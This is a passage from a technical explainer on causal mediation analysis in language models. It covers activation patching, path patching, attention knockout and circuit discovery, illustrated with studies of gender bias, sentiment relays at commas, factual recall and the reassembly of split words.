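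Vig and colleagues' first dataset combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, which gave 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". The treatment replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. The outcome $y$ was the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect for this sentence was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest model. In a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights it was 0.12, so the bias comes from training.

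For each neuron (one number in a hidden state), they ran the original sentence with that neuron set to its value in the altered sentence. This is noising if the "nurse" prompt counts as the clean one. Changing the most influential 4 per cent of neurons had as much effect as changing all, and 57 per cent of those neurons were in the embedding layer or the first layer above it.

This concentration in the early layers is less informative than it looks, because Vig and colleagues changed neurons only at the position of the profession, the word that the treatment replaces. Replacing the whole embedding there amounts to replacing the word, so the embedding layer must carry the entire effect. At later layers, some of the information may already have moved to other positions. The experiment does not show whether "said" or "that" relays the gender to the answer.

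A second experiment used attention heads as mediators, with sentences from the Winobias and Winogender datasets. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as possible continuations. The first continuation suggests that "she" is the nurse and the second that "she" is the farmer. The treatment changed "she" to "he", and the mediators were the attention weights from the pronoun to the other words. For the main results, Vig and colleagues dropped sentences with a negative total effect, then the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest total effects. The average total effect on Winobias was then 0.25 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.115 without the filter.

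Changing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Across four of the GPT-2 models, the share of heads needed was 6 to 8 per cent on Winobias and 4 to 5 per cent on Winogender. A few heads can therefore reproduce the net effect, but many of the other heads also influenced the result by reducing the effect, which cancelled part of what the strongest heads contributed.

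When Vig and colleagues changed all heads together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest. The two also came close to adding up to the total, which surprised them in such a nonlinear model. Their appendix shows that the sum is exact if, for every sentence $u$,

$$y_{1,M(1)}(u) - y_{1,M(0)}(u) = y_{0,M(1)}(u) - y_{0,M(0)}(u),$$

where 0 now stands for the original sentence and 1 for the altered one. This is the no-interaction assumption: changing the mediator has the same effect under either prompt, so noising and denoising agree. Comparing the two sides for every head and every Winobias sentence, they found a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an $R^2$ of 0.78. The assumption therefore held well on average but less reliably for a given head in a given sentence. The small size of the effects may have helped, since even a strongly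 nonlinear function is nearly linear over a short distance.

The decomposition is trivial for neurons, because setting every neuron at the profession's position to its value in the altered run reproduces that run. The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect, and the direct effect is zero.

The attention experiment could not identify a mediating position either. The pronoun is both the word that changes and the last word of the prompt, so there is no position in between. The experiment measured how much of the effect passes through changes in which words the pronoun attends to.

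The pattern carried over only partly to other models. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text from left to right, showed a similar concentration in a few heads. In BERT-large, which fills in masked words, the concentration appeared only under some methods of scoring the two-word continuations.

### Prompts, outcomes and mediators

A researcher can compute every mixed output but still has to choose which ones to compute. The first step is to choose the prompts, because an effect is always the effect of a particular change. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender cue but also removes the occupation, so a component that responds to occupations in general could carry part of the measured effect without encoding gender.

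Comparing unmatched prompts allows confounding, as in medical studies. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of two models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, that produce toxic text. They argued that the topic of a conversation can influence both the prompt and the toxicity of the reply, so a component may look responsible for toxicity when it actually responds to a political topic. In preliminary experiments, they grouped prompts into three topics and adjusted for topic statistically. Responsibility for toxicity then appeared to be spread over more MLPs.

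Fotouhi and colleagues' method reweights recorded runs instead of creating mixed ones, and it requires that any prompt could have occurred with any state of the mediator. They acknowledge that a neural network may violate this condition because the prompt determines the state, and they tried to ease the problem by compressing prompts and states to 25 dimensions. The problem does not arise with matched prompts and direct intervention.

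The outcome measure affects both the size of an effect and whether its parts add up. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* warns epidemiologists that total effects expressed as ratios do not generally equal the sum of direct and indirect parts. In the "nurse" sentence, the total effect is about 4.5 on the logit scale. Suppose the path through the mediator and the path around it each contributed half of that, with no interaction. Each alone would multiply the ratio of the two pronouns by about 9.7, a proportional effect of 8.7. The two effects sum to about 17, but the total proportional effect is 92.6, so the remaining 75 or so would look like interaction.

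This may explain part of what Vig and colleagues call synergy among neurons. In GPT-2 small, the effects of single neurons added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. If a hundred components each raise a ratio by 4 per cent, their single effects also add up to 4, but together they multiply the ratio by about 50. When Vig and colleagues repeated selected analyses with three other measures, the broad patterns held, although the effects looked less concentrated in absolute terms.

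For the choice of mediator, the most systematic guide is the survey by Mueller and colleagues, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026. Earlier surveys grouped studies by method. This one groups them by the kind of node that researchers treat as the mediator:

| Mediator | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|
| Full layer | the whole vector that a layer outputs |
| Submodule | the output of a layer's attention block or MLP |
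| Attention head | the output or attention weights of one head |
| Neuron or set of neurons | one or more numbers in a vector |
| Direction or subspace | a weighted combination of many neurons |

The kinds of mediator differ in how finely they divide the model and how easy they are to search. One can test each neuron in a vector of $n$ neurons, but testing every combination means testing $2^n$ subsets. A meaningful feature may also correspond to a direction across many neurons rather than to any set of them. Mueller and colleagues note that finding such directions requires a tool outside the original model, such as a classifier or an autoencoder.

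A mediator can have a large indirect effect without being a good explanation. The entire network, treated as a single mediator, accounts for the whole effect but does not show which components produce it. Mueller and colleagues therefore also ask whether an explanation uses few components (sparsity), holds across a wide range of inputs (generality), covers only the behaviour in question (selectivity) and matches what the original model does (faithfulness).

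Researchers choose the token position separately from the kind of effect they measure. Changing a neuron at all thirteen positions of the film sentence measures the effect it carries anywhere in the sentence, while changing it only at the ninth position, the comma, measures the effect it carries there.

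## How mediation through a token position is measured

The mixed outputs for the comma in the film sentence were invented figures. Researchers measure real ones with activation patching, in which they replace one hidden state during a run with its value from a run on another prompt, then let the model finish. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, describes the procedure as two prompts and three forward passes, where a forward pass is one complete run from the tokens to the logits.

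### Activation patching

1. Write pairs of prompts that have the same number of tokens, differ only in the feature under study and lead to different answers. Drop any pair on which the model does not give the expected answers.
2. Run the model on both prompts. Record the two logit differences and store the hidden states.
3. Start a third run on one of the prompts. Once the model has computed layer $l$, overwrite its state at position $i$ with the state stored from the same layer and position of the other prompt.
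4. Let the model compute everything downstream, and record the new logit difference.
5. Divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs.
6. Average over the pairs, then repeat for every other position and layer.

In denoising, the third run starts from the corrupted prompt, and the score is

$$s_{i,l} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

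Noising starts from the clean prompt, and the numerator becomes $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}$. With the film figures, the comma's state after layer 6 scores 40 per cent by denoising (from −2 up to 0, out of a total gap of 5) and 80 per cent by noising (from 3 down to −1). The two estimates differ because the comma and its bypass interact. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats denoising as a test of whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the quality of replies, makes the same distinction and uses noising by default.

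The logit difference can compare any two candidate answers. *For What Reason?* (2026), which studies how models represent causes and contrasts, uses "able" and "unable".

Dividing by the total effect in step 5 puts pairs with large and small effects on one scale. But when the total effect is small, as it is when paths cancel, the percentage is inflated, and one such pair can dominate the average. It is safer to average the numerators and denominators separately and report both averages.

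### Reading the map

The scores form a grid with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. For example, an invented twelve-layer model is linear, so every row sums to 100 per cent. In it, 60 per cent of the effect travels through the comma and 40 per cent goes directly from "great" to "were".

| State after | "great" | comma | "were" | all other positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
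| Layer 3 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 6 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Layer 9 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Layer 12 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Two cells of the map have the same score for every model, even one with random weights. Putting the embedding of "great" into the "terrible" prompt recreates the clean prompt, so the changed word scores 100 per cent in the embedding row. After the last layer, the logits depend only on the state at the last position, so "were" scores 100 per cent there and every other position scores zero. The columns to the left of the changed word are zero in every row because of the causal mask.

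Bright spots in the two corners are therefore expected. The region between them is informative because it shows in which layers the effect leaves the changed word, in which layers it reaches the last position, and whether it appears in a third column on the way.

A score also does not measure how much information a state contains. "Great" scores zero after layer 6 because no later layer uses the difference in its state, even though a probe could probably still recover the adjective from that state.

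### The same-token control

Suppose the two prompts described the film as "great and moving" and "terrible and dull". Patching the second adjective might restore half the effect, but "moving" is itself positive, so the patch would not show whether that position had relayed anything from "great".

A test for a relay must use a position that holds the same token in both prompts, as the comma does, so that any difference in the position's state must have arrived by attention. On the map, a relay therefore scores zero in the embedding row and nonzero further up. The information may still have passed through another position on its way from "great".

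In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once, and the model gave it a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of their examples. For the corrupted prompt, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones and left the rest unchanged. Every name was a single token, so the positions lined up. The word "went" is therefore identical in both versions, and if patching the state at its position changes the answer, that state must contain information about the names.

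### Information that has already moved on

In the table, 60 per cent of the effect passes through the comma, but a researcher who patches the comma only after layer 9 finds no effect, because information from the comma has already reached the last position by then. A patch at layer $l$ measures only the effect of information that later layers take from that state.

A patch at a single layer can also come too early. Suppose the comma mediates 60 per cent of the effect. It picks up the information for half of this in layer 2 and passes it on in layer 4, then picks up the rest in layer 6 and passes that on in layer 8. A patch after layer 3 or layer 7 scores 30 per cent, and no single-layer patch scores 60. In the noising version, later attention layers restore the information at the comma after the early patch, because they read the intact state of "great" again.

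Patching the comma's state at every layer in the same run prevents this. The mediator is now the whole column of states, and the score measures how much of the effect passes through the comma at any layer. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a route that leaves the column cannot return, and in a linear model the score counts each route through the comma once. The score no longer shows at which layers the information arrived or left.

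Later positions receive information from the comma only through its keys and values in each attention head. A researcher can therefore patch those keys and values in one layer, without patching the comma's own column, to measure how much of the effect passes from the comma to later positions in that layer.

A cruder method, attention knockout, cuts the edges altogether. The experimenter sets the chosen attention weights to zero, usually by masking them before the softmax, so the remaining weights increase and still sum to one.

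Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used knockout on models that turn an image into a grid of tokens and answer questions about it. They blocked attention from every token after the image to the tokens that showed a given object, in groups of four layers. This hurt performance most in the early to middle layers of the LLaVA-1.5 models and in the middle to later layers of InternVL-3.5. Blocking one layer at a time did less harm, especially when the task was to name the object. They infer that the model gathers information about the object over several layers, in which case the other layers can still transfer that information when one is blocked.

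Unlike patching, knockout removes everything that travels along an edge, including whatever is the same under both prompts. If later layers rely on a constant that the comma supplies, cutting the comma's outgoing edges will damage the answer even if the comma does not relay the opinion. Cutting only the edge from "great" to the comma leaves other routes open, since the opinion can still reach the comma through "start" or "finish". Knockout is good for finding the layers in which a transfer matters, but patching is needed to measure the share of an effect that a position carries.

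### Path patching

A node's score covers every route that leaves it. Path patching separates the routes by changing what one component, the sender, gives to another, the receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced it for attention heads, in five steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the new one, and store the output of every head.
2. Fix every head at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the new prompt.
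3. Run the original prompt under these settings. The model recomputes the MLPs and the normalisation steps.
4. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run. It may be a query, a key, a value or the final residual stream.
5. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver's input set to the recorded value. Let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

Step 3 freezes the other heads, so the sender's change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. In step 5, that change can affect the answer only through the receiver.

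The small network with three paths from an earlier section can serve as an example. It has $z = 2x$ at the comma, $w = z + 3x$ at "reviews" and $y = w + 4z$, so at $x = 1$ the values are $z = 2$, $w = 5$ and $y = 13$. Ordinary noising sets $z$ to zero and recomputes $w$, which lowers $y$ by 10, to 3. Path patching divides this 10 between the comma's two routes to $y$. If only $y$ receives the changed $z$ and $w$ stays frozen at 5, $y$ falls by 8. If only $w$ receives it, $w$ drops to 3 while $y$ still uses the original $z$, and $y$ falls by 2.

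Wang and colleagues used the method to work backwards from the answer in the sentence about Mary and John. They first looked for heads whose output at the last position affected the logits directly, and found heads that copy "Mary" to the output. They then found four heads that shape the queries of those heads and attend mostly to the second "John". The values that these four read at that position come from two groups of earlier heads. Both groups attend from the second "John", one to the first "John" and the other to "went", the word after the first "John". Finally, they found two heads that affect the second group through its keys at "went", and both attend mainly to the previous token.

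One chain therefore runs from "John" to "went", then to the second "John" and on to the last word of the prompt. The key at "went" encodes that "John" came just before, which causes the second "John" to attend to "went". Later heads use the result as a signal that the name is a repeat and as a pointer to where it first occurred. "Went" therefore does not relay the name in the way the comma might relay an opinion. A position can mediate an effect by steering attention, without its value carrying the content of the changed word.

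Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They copy each node once for every node that reads it, and continue back to the input, until each path has its own copy of the input. For the three-path network this gives

$$y = 2x_a + 3x_b + 8x_c,$$

where the three copies of $x$ belong to the paths through both nodes, through "reviews" alone and through the comma alone. One can now give the clean word to some paths and the corrupted word to the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the result is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

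They also do the reverse, patching every path except those they think matter and checking that the output stays the same. Their main example is a two-layer model that completes repeated phrases. After "I missed you so bad I missed you so", it predicts "bad", because second-layer heads at the last "so" attend to a position whose previous word was "so". The simplest account has a few paths, including one in which a single first-layer head passes information about the previous word to the position of "bad". These paths scored 28.2 per cent on a scale where zero means no better than ignoring the second-layer heads and 100 per cent means the same loss as the full model on every example.

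Adding paths raised the figure to 73.5 per cent. Some of the gain came from letting the key at "bad" depend on several preceding words, so that the relay held more than the previous token, and some came from a separate head that tends to repeat any word that has already appeared. Even a perfect figure would show only that the chosen paths are sufficient. If a model decides by majority vote among identical components, any majority of them fully explains its output, even though the others carry the same information.

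### Node scores and path effects in a jet classifier

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) illustrates which questions node scores leave unanswered. It studies a small transformer that sorts jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments, by whether they came from a top quark. The model's four main layers have four attention heads each. Rai and Ganguly corrupted an input by replacing the jet's particles with those of another jet, then inserted the clean output of one head at a time into the corrupted run.

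They call the resulting scores direct effects, but every later component responds to the patch, so these are ordinary node scores that cover all routes. They also measured path effects, which are how much one head's output changes when they restore an earlier head's clean output. L0H1 means head 1 in layer 0.

| Head | Node score | Path effect from L0H1 | Path effect on L3H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | +4.25 | – | 1.35 |
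| L0H2 | −1.92 | – | 0.86 |
| L1H0 | −1.13 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| L1H1 | −2.95 | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| L1H3 | −2.48 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| L3H3 | +0.71 | 1.35 | – |

The node scores pick out L0H1 but do not show whether its signal travels straight to L3H3 or through the heads in layer 1. The path effects show that L0H1 strongly changes all three layer 1 heads, and that each of those changes L3H3. Rai and Ganguly conclude that L0H1 is a source, the layer 1 heads are relays and L3H3 reads out the result. The layer 1 heads have negative node scores, which might suggest that they only interfere, but a separate test supports a useful role for L1H3. When Rai and Ganguly switched off all heads outside a growing set, adding L1H3 to the four already in the set raised the area under the curve, a measure of how well the model separates the two classes, from 0.909 to 0.947.

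The evidence for the complete route is weaker than the diagram of source, relay and readout suggests. A path effect here is a change in a head's output, which may not affect the classification. The path effect of 1.35 from L0H1 to L3H3 also combines the direct route with any routes through the heads in between, because Rai and Ganguly did not freeze those heads as Wang and colleagues did.

The node scores are also divided by a very small total effect. The average logit difference was 0.021 in the clean runs and 0.089 in the corrupted ones, so the total effect was −0.068. A score of +4.25 therefore means that patching L0H1 lowered the output by about 0.29. The full model's average output is about 3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for the others, so the near-zero averages in these runs suggest that the sample mixed both kinds and that their changes largely cancelled.

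The nodes in this study are attention heads, and the experiment patches each one across the whole jet. "Relay" therefore means a stage between layers, and the experiment does not show which particle positions, if any, pass information on.

### Circuits with token positions

Researchers often use automatic searches to find the whole set of components behind a behaviour, called a circuit. Many of these searches give each connection a single score, summed over all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. A connection that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero, and a connection with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

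Both errors were measured in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. For the first error, ranking connections with and without cancellation between positions gave two lists that differed in 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of connections. Lists made by one method from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9 per cent. For the second error, the figures were 17.5 and 3.6 per cent.

Haklay and colleagues give every head and MLP a separate node at each position. Some edges stay within a position, and others cross from one position to another inside an attention head. Crossing edges come in three kinds, for the query, key and value vectors. To score a crossing edge, they replace its vector with the corresponding one from the other prompt, recompute the head's output, and use a gradient to estimate how the change affects the answer.

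Treating positions separately is difficult when prompts differ in length, because their tokens do not line up. One prompt may ask about "the war" and another about "the Black Plague", which takes more tokens. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", that occur in the same order in every example, and call this list of spans a schema. They add up the edge scores between each pair of spans, average over examples, and choose a circuit defined over spans. To test the circuit on a given prompt, they map each span back to that prompt's tokens.

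A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write the schema and apply it. The circuits improved when the model also received a saliency mask marking the input tokens to which the output was most sensitive. In prompts about the years of a war, the model put all four digits of the start year in one span without the mask, but with it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did. Saliency is used here only to help choose which tokens get their own span, and the connections in the circuit are then chosen by their edge scores.

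In tests on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits chose the same next token as the full model about as often as pooled circuits with many more edges. On the war-year prompts, Haklay and colleagues reported that position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this saving comes from how edges are counted, because a pooled circuit has to include each chosen edge at every position, even where it does nothing. But a pooled search also cannot represent an edge that matters only at the comma, which is the kind of edge researchers look for when they study mediating positions. The position-aware method can fail in the same way on a smaller scale, because it adds up scores within each span, and opposite effects inside a long span can cancel.

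### Choosing the corrupted prompt

A map shows the effect of one particular change, so a different corrupted prompt can give a different map. For example, replacing "great" with "terrible" swaps one opinion adjective for another, so a state that encodes only the presence of an opinion adjective is the same in both runs and scores zero. If noise replaces the word instead, that state may score highly.

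Wang and colleagues showed how much the choice can matter with a single set of four heads, the ones that read from the second "John". They patched the output of these heads with values from several altered versions of the sentence:

| Replacement values come from a sentence with | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| no change | 3.55 |
| different names in the same places | 2.45 |
| the first mentions of the two names swapped | −0.99 |
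| the roles of the two names exchanged throughout | −3.16 |

The noising effect of the same heads is 1.1, 4.5 or 6.7 logits, depending on which altered sentence is used. The heads carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and a stronger one for where it first occurred, and each altered sentence changes a different combination of them. A researcher who used only the first altered sentence would have concluded that these heads matter little.

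Random noise changes many features at once. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. They either replaced the number with another number or added noise to its embedding. For head 5.6, the noise cut the probability that the continuation was a number from 88.1 to 82.5 per cent, while patching from a prompt with another number left it at 88.0 per cent. They suspect that this head helps the model recognise that the token is a number, which it still is after the replacement but not after the noise.

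Noise can also push a model into states that do not occur in ordinary use. Rai and Ganguly added noise at scales from 0.05 to 2 times the natural spread of their data. At every scale, the jet classifier classified the jet, with high confidence, as not coming from a top quark. This reversed the sign of the total effect, so the scores were not comparable with the earlier ones. When they exchanged whole jets instead, every head in the table kept its sign, and L0H1 scored +3.78 rather than +4.25.

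Swapping one word for its opposite is usually the better choice for testing whether a comma relays information, because it keeps the token positions aligned and the input close to text the model is familiar with. *How to use and interpret activation patching* still advises trying several corrupted prompts. For images, Schaumlöffel and colleagues erased the object and filled the gap with plausible background. They kept only the images in which the model found the object before the edit but not after.

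### Choosing the outcome measure

*How to use and interpret activation patching* reports that most effects of patching add up in logits, and warns that probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide the others. Suppose only two answers are possible and the logit difference is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted one. Patching three states separately restores 4, 6 and 8 of the 12 logits. Their scores are 33, 50 and 67 per cent in logits, but 12, 50 and 88 per cent in the probability of the right answer. The probability map looks sharper, and one position appears to account for nearly all of the effect, although the effects inside the model are the same. Counting right answers widens the gap further, giving the first state 0 per cent and the third 100 per cent.

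A position that raises the logits of "positive" and "negative" equally has no effect on the logit difference, even if it is the reason the model predicts an opinion word at all. For their number prompts, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole distribution over next words has changed. It detects such a position, but it also detects changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the question.

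The result also depends on whether one takes absolute values before or after averaging. If the comma's state raises the logit difference by 2 in half of the pairs and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, but the average size of its effect is 2. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a case in which this cancellation is useful. When the questions ask which of two animals is bigger, adding the same questions with "smaller" cancels the effect of a component that merely favours the more common animal name, but not the effect of one that compares sizes.

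Longer answers need a measure that covers several tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked their models for the coordinates of a box around an object and measured perplexity, which falls as the model gives the correct tokens more probability. They left out brackets and other fixed symbols because the model predicts these almost perfectly with or without the object, so including them would have obscured changes in the few tokens that depend on the image.

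## Experiments that found mediating positions

### Facts at the last token of a name

In 2022 Meng and colleagues asked where GPT-2 XL holds the information it needs to complete a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the embeddings of the name, which made "Seattle" much less likely, and then restored one clean hidden state at a time to see which ones made "Seattle" likely again. They called this method causal tracing. It is a form of denoising that corrupts the input with noise instead of using a second sentence.

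Clean states at the last position restored the answer in late layers, as they do in any model. Unexpectedly, clean states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also restored it. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs at this position retrieve facts about the subject and attention later carries them to the end of the prompt.

The last token of the name does not pass the same-token control, because the noise covers the whole name. Restoring a state there also restores the token's own contribution. Comparing rows of the map can separate this contribution from that of earlier tokens. If restoring a middle-layer state recovers more of the answer than restoring the token's clean embedding, the surplus must come from earlier tokens, because the middle-layer state reflects their clean values and the embedding does not. On that reading, the model collects information from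 the rest of the name at its last token.

It is less certain what that information is. Noise removes every sign that the prompt is about a landmark, so a restored state could help by identifying the particular building or only by indicating that the subject is a building. Swapping one landmark for another, instead of adding noise, would distinguish these possibilities.

### Sentiment at nouns and commas

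A year later, Tigges and colleagues studied positions whose own tokens express no opinion. In GPT-2 small they used the template

> I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is

and changed the adjective and the verb together, for example from "incredible" and "enjoyed" to "horrible" and "hated". Most of the heads that act on the answer read these two words directly from the last position. Head 8.5 (head 5 in layer 8) instead reads mainly from the second "movie", and head 9.2 reads from both the adjective and that noun. Path patching showed that heads 7.1 and 7.5 write sentiment at the noun, where 8.5 and 9.2 pick it up. Changing only what 7.1 and 7.5 pass on by this route shifted the logit difference by 7 and 4 per cent. Other positions showed no such effect. In this template, then, the relay is the noun just before the answer, not the comma, and most of the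 effect bypasses it.

Tigges and colleagues found that commas became important in a harder task, which required a larger model, Pythia-2.8b. The prompt describes two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, says that both have received an invitation to a gala, and ends with "Jack feels very". The outcome is the logit of "excited" minus that of "nervous". The heads with the largest direct effect on the answer attend mostly to the second "Jack" and to "feels". At those two positions, several heads attend mostly to the comma after "Jack loves parties". Path patching confirmed that these heads depend partly on information at the comma. Along one route, the preference therefore passes from the phrase through two intermediate positions, first the comma and then the second "Jack" or "feels", before reaching "very".

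Tigges and colleagues measured how much of a phrase's effect passes through its commas by patching the attention heads' value vectors at chosen positions. They froze all attention weights at their original values because a changed comma could otherwise receive less attention. Patching the whole phrase, including the commas, lowered the logit difference by 75 per cent. Patching the phrase while keeping the commas' original values lowered it by 38 per cent, and patching only the commas lowered it by 37 per cent.

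The effect through the comma and the effect that bypasses it add up to the total effect, so the two paths hardly interact in this experiment. This may be partly because the attention weights were frozen. With fixed weights, each head's output is a weighted sum of the values it reads, which removes one source of interaction. Freezing the weights also excludes any influence the comma has by redirecting attention, as "went" does in the sentence about Mary and John. The 37 per cent therefore measures the effect of the comma's values under fixed attention weights, which may differ from the comma's full indirect effect.

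Tigges and colleagues also tested prompts with irrelevant text after each preference, such as a sentence about a red hat. Each preference phrase in these prompts ended with a full stop. They divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
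| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

They infer that the model relies more on summaries when the original words are further away. But the ratios alone cannot show whether a rise comes from the full stops carrying more or from the phrases carrying less while the full stops stay the same. Distance is also not the only influence, since the corresponding ratio for the commas in the first experiment was 37/38, or 0.97, with no irrelevant text.

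### Film reviews written by people

The template prompts place punctuation where a summary would be useful. Tigges and colleagues tested ordinary text using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so the starting accuracy was 100 per cent.

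This experiment used ablation instead of patching. The researchers had used the template reviews to find a sentiment direction, a line through the space of hidden states with positive text towards one end and negative text towards the other. Directional ablation removes only the part of a hidden state that lies along this line.

| What the experimenters removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall in accuracy |
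|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38 points |
| Random directions at every token | under 1% | under 1% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Everything at commas except the average comma state | 17% | 19 points |

Guessing between two answers is right 50 per cent of the time, so there were 50 points to lose. The 38 points are 76 per cent of these, and the 18 points are 36 per cent. The study's summary gives these percentages and attributes nearly half of the damage to commas.

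That share depends on the outcome measure. Commas account for 18 of the 38 points of accuracy lost, or 47 per cent, but for only 18 of the 71 percentage points of logit difference lost, or 25 per cent. The shares differ because accuracy does not fall in proportion to the logit difference. Losing the first 18 per cent of the logit difference lowers accuracy by 18 points, and losing the next 53 per cent lowers it by only 20 more. A quarter is the safer estimate because effects inside the model are closer to additive in logits than in accuracy.

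The last row of the table addresses the main weakness of ablation, which is that removing a direction could also remove a constant that later layers need, as zeroing $h$ does in Network C. Replacing each comma's state with the average comma state keeps such a constant, but it did the same damage. The model must therefore have lost something that varies from one comma to another, and since the token is always a comma, this variation must come from the surrounding text. The agreement between the two rows also suggests that most of what commas contribute to this task lies along the sentiment direction.

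Ablation does not trace the source of that information, because it changes no words in the reviews, and a comma in a natural review may follow several opinion words or none. The party prompts show a change of preference passing through a comma, whereas the reviews show only that the model uses sentiment held at commas.

### Fragments of words

The cleanest demonstration of relaying concerns the model's first steps in reading a word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how a model reassembles a word from several tokens. They took English words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token and fed them to the model in pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", so that the intact word could serve as a reference. They measured what they call canonicity, the cosine similarity between the state at the last fragment and the state at the intact word, both after layer 30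 of 32 (counting from zero). A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

Some splits work much better than others. "Po" and "or" reach 0.91, while "err" and "or" reach only 0.48 for "error". Such a pair passes the same-token control because the second fragment is the same in both runs. Busigin and Pinter collected 6,409 of these pairs, inserted parts of the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word.

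Before layer 1, patching the second position did nothing, since it still held only the embedding of "or". Patching the output of attention in layer 1 closed 53 per cent of the gap, more than any other component at any layer. Two controls support the interpretation:

- Taking the same output from an unrelated word closed only 8 per cent of the gap, so the patch has to come from the right word.
- Patching between ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed 6.2 per cent, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words on the same measure. The large effect is therefore specific to putting a word together.

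The signal from the first fragment points only weakly towards the word's normal embedding, so it does not yet represent the whole word. Three attention heads carry most of this signal. In a second set of pairs, which differed only in the second fragment, patching the attention output closed 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the layer's MLP output closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore carries information specific to the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with the second fragment, which is already at that position.

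A word split into only two pieces has no position between source and destination, so Busigin and Pinter split words into as many as six. One of their pairs is "ant-ic-ipa-tion" and "part-ic-ipa-tion", which differ only in the first piece. The positions of "ic" and "ipa" hold the same tokens in both runs, as the comma's position does in the film sentence.

The first hint of relaying was that longer words needed more layers. For two-token words, the state at the last position could close 80 per cent of the gap after layer 2. Three-token words needed 5 layers and six-token words needed 6. When only the middle token of a three-token word differed, 3 layers were enough. Attention lets the last position read the first one directly at any distance, so a delay that depends on distance suggests that some information passes through positions in between.

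To test this, Busigin and Pinter ran the successful split, replaced the state at one middle position after one layer with the corresponding state from the failed split, and measured how much canonicity fell at the end of the word. In five-token words, each middle position mattered only within a window of two or three layers, and the window was about one layer deeper for each successive position. Position 2 had its largest effect at layer 2, whether the word had three, four or five tokens. Position 3 had its largest effect at layer 3.

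One would expect such a window from a relay, since a patch at a single layer can come too early or too late.

Corrupting all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 9 per cent in three-token words, which have one middle position, and by up to 21 per cent in five-token words, which have three. These are percentages of the undisturbed score, not of the total effect. In the two-token pairs, the match to the successful word was about 0.95 in the successful run and 0.43 in the failed one, so even replacing the whole input would lower it by only 55 per cent. If longer words have similar scores, the middle positions carry roughly 16 per cent of the effect in three-token words and 38 per cent in five-token words. The rest goes directly from the first token to the last or leaves the middle positions at other layers.

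The joint loss was also 1.4 times the sum of the single losses in four-token words and 1.6 times in five-token words. In five-token words, the three single losses added up to about 13 per cent, while the joint loss was 21 per cent. The other relays partly compensate when only one fails.

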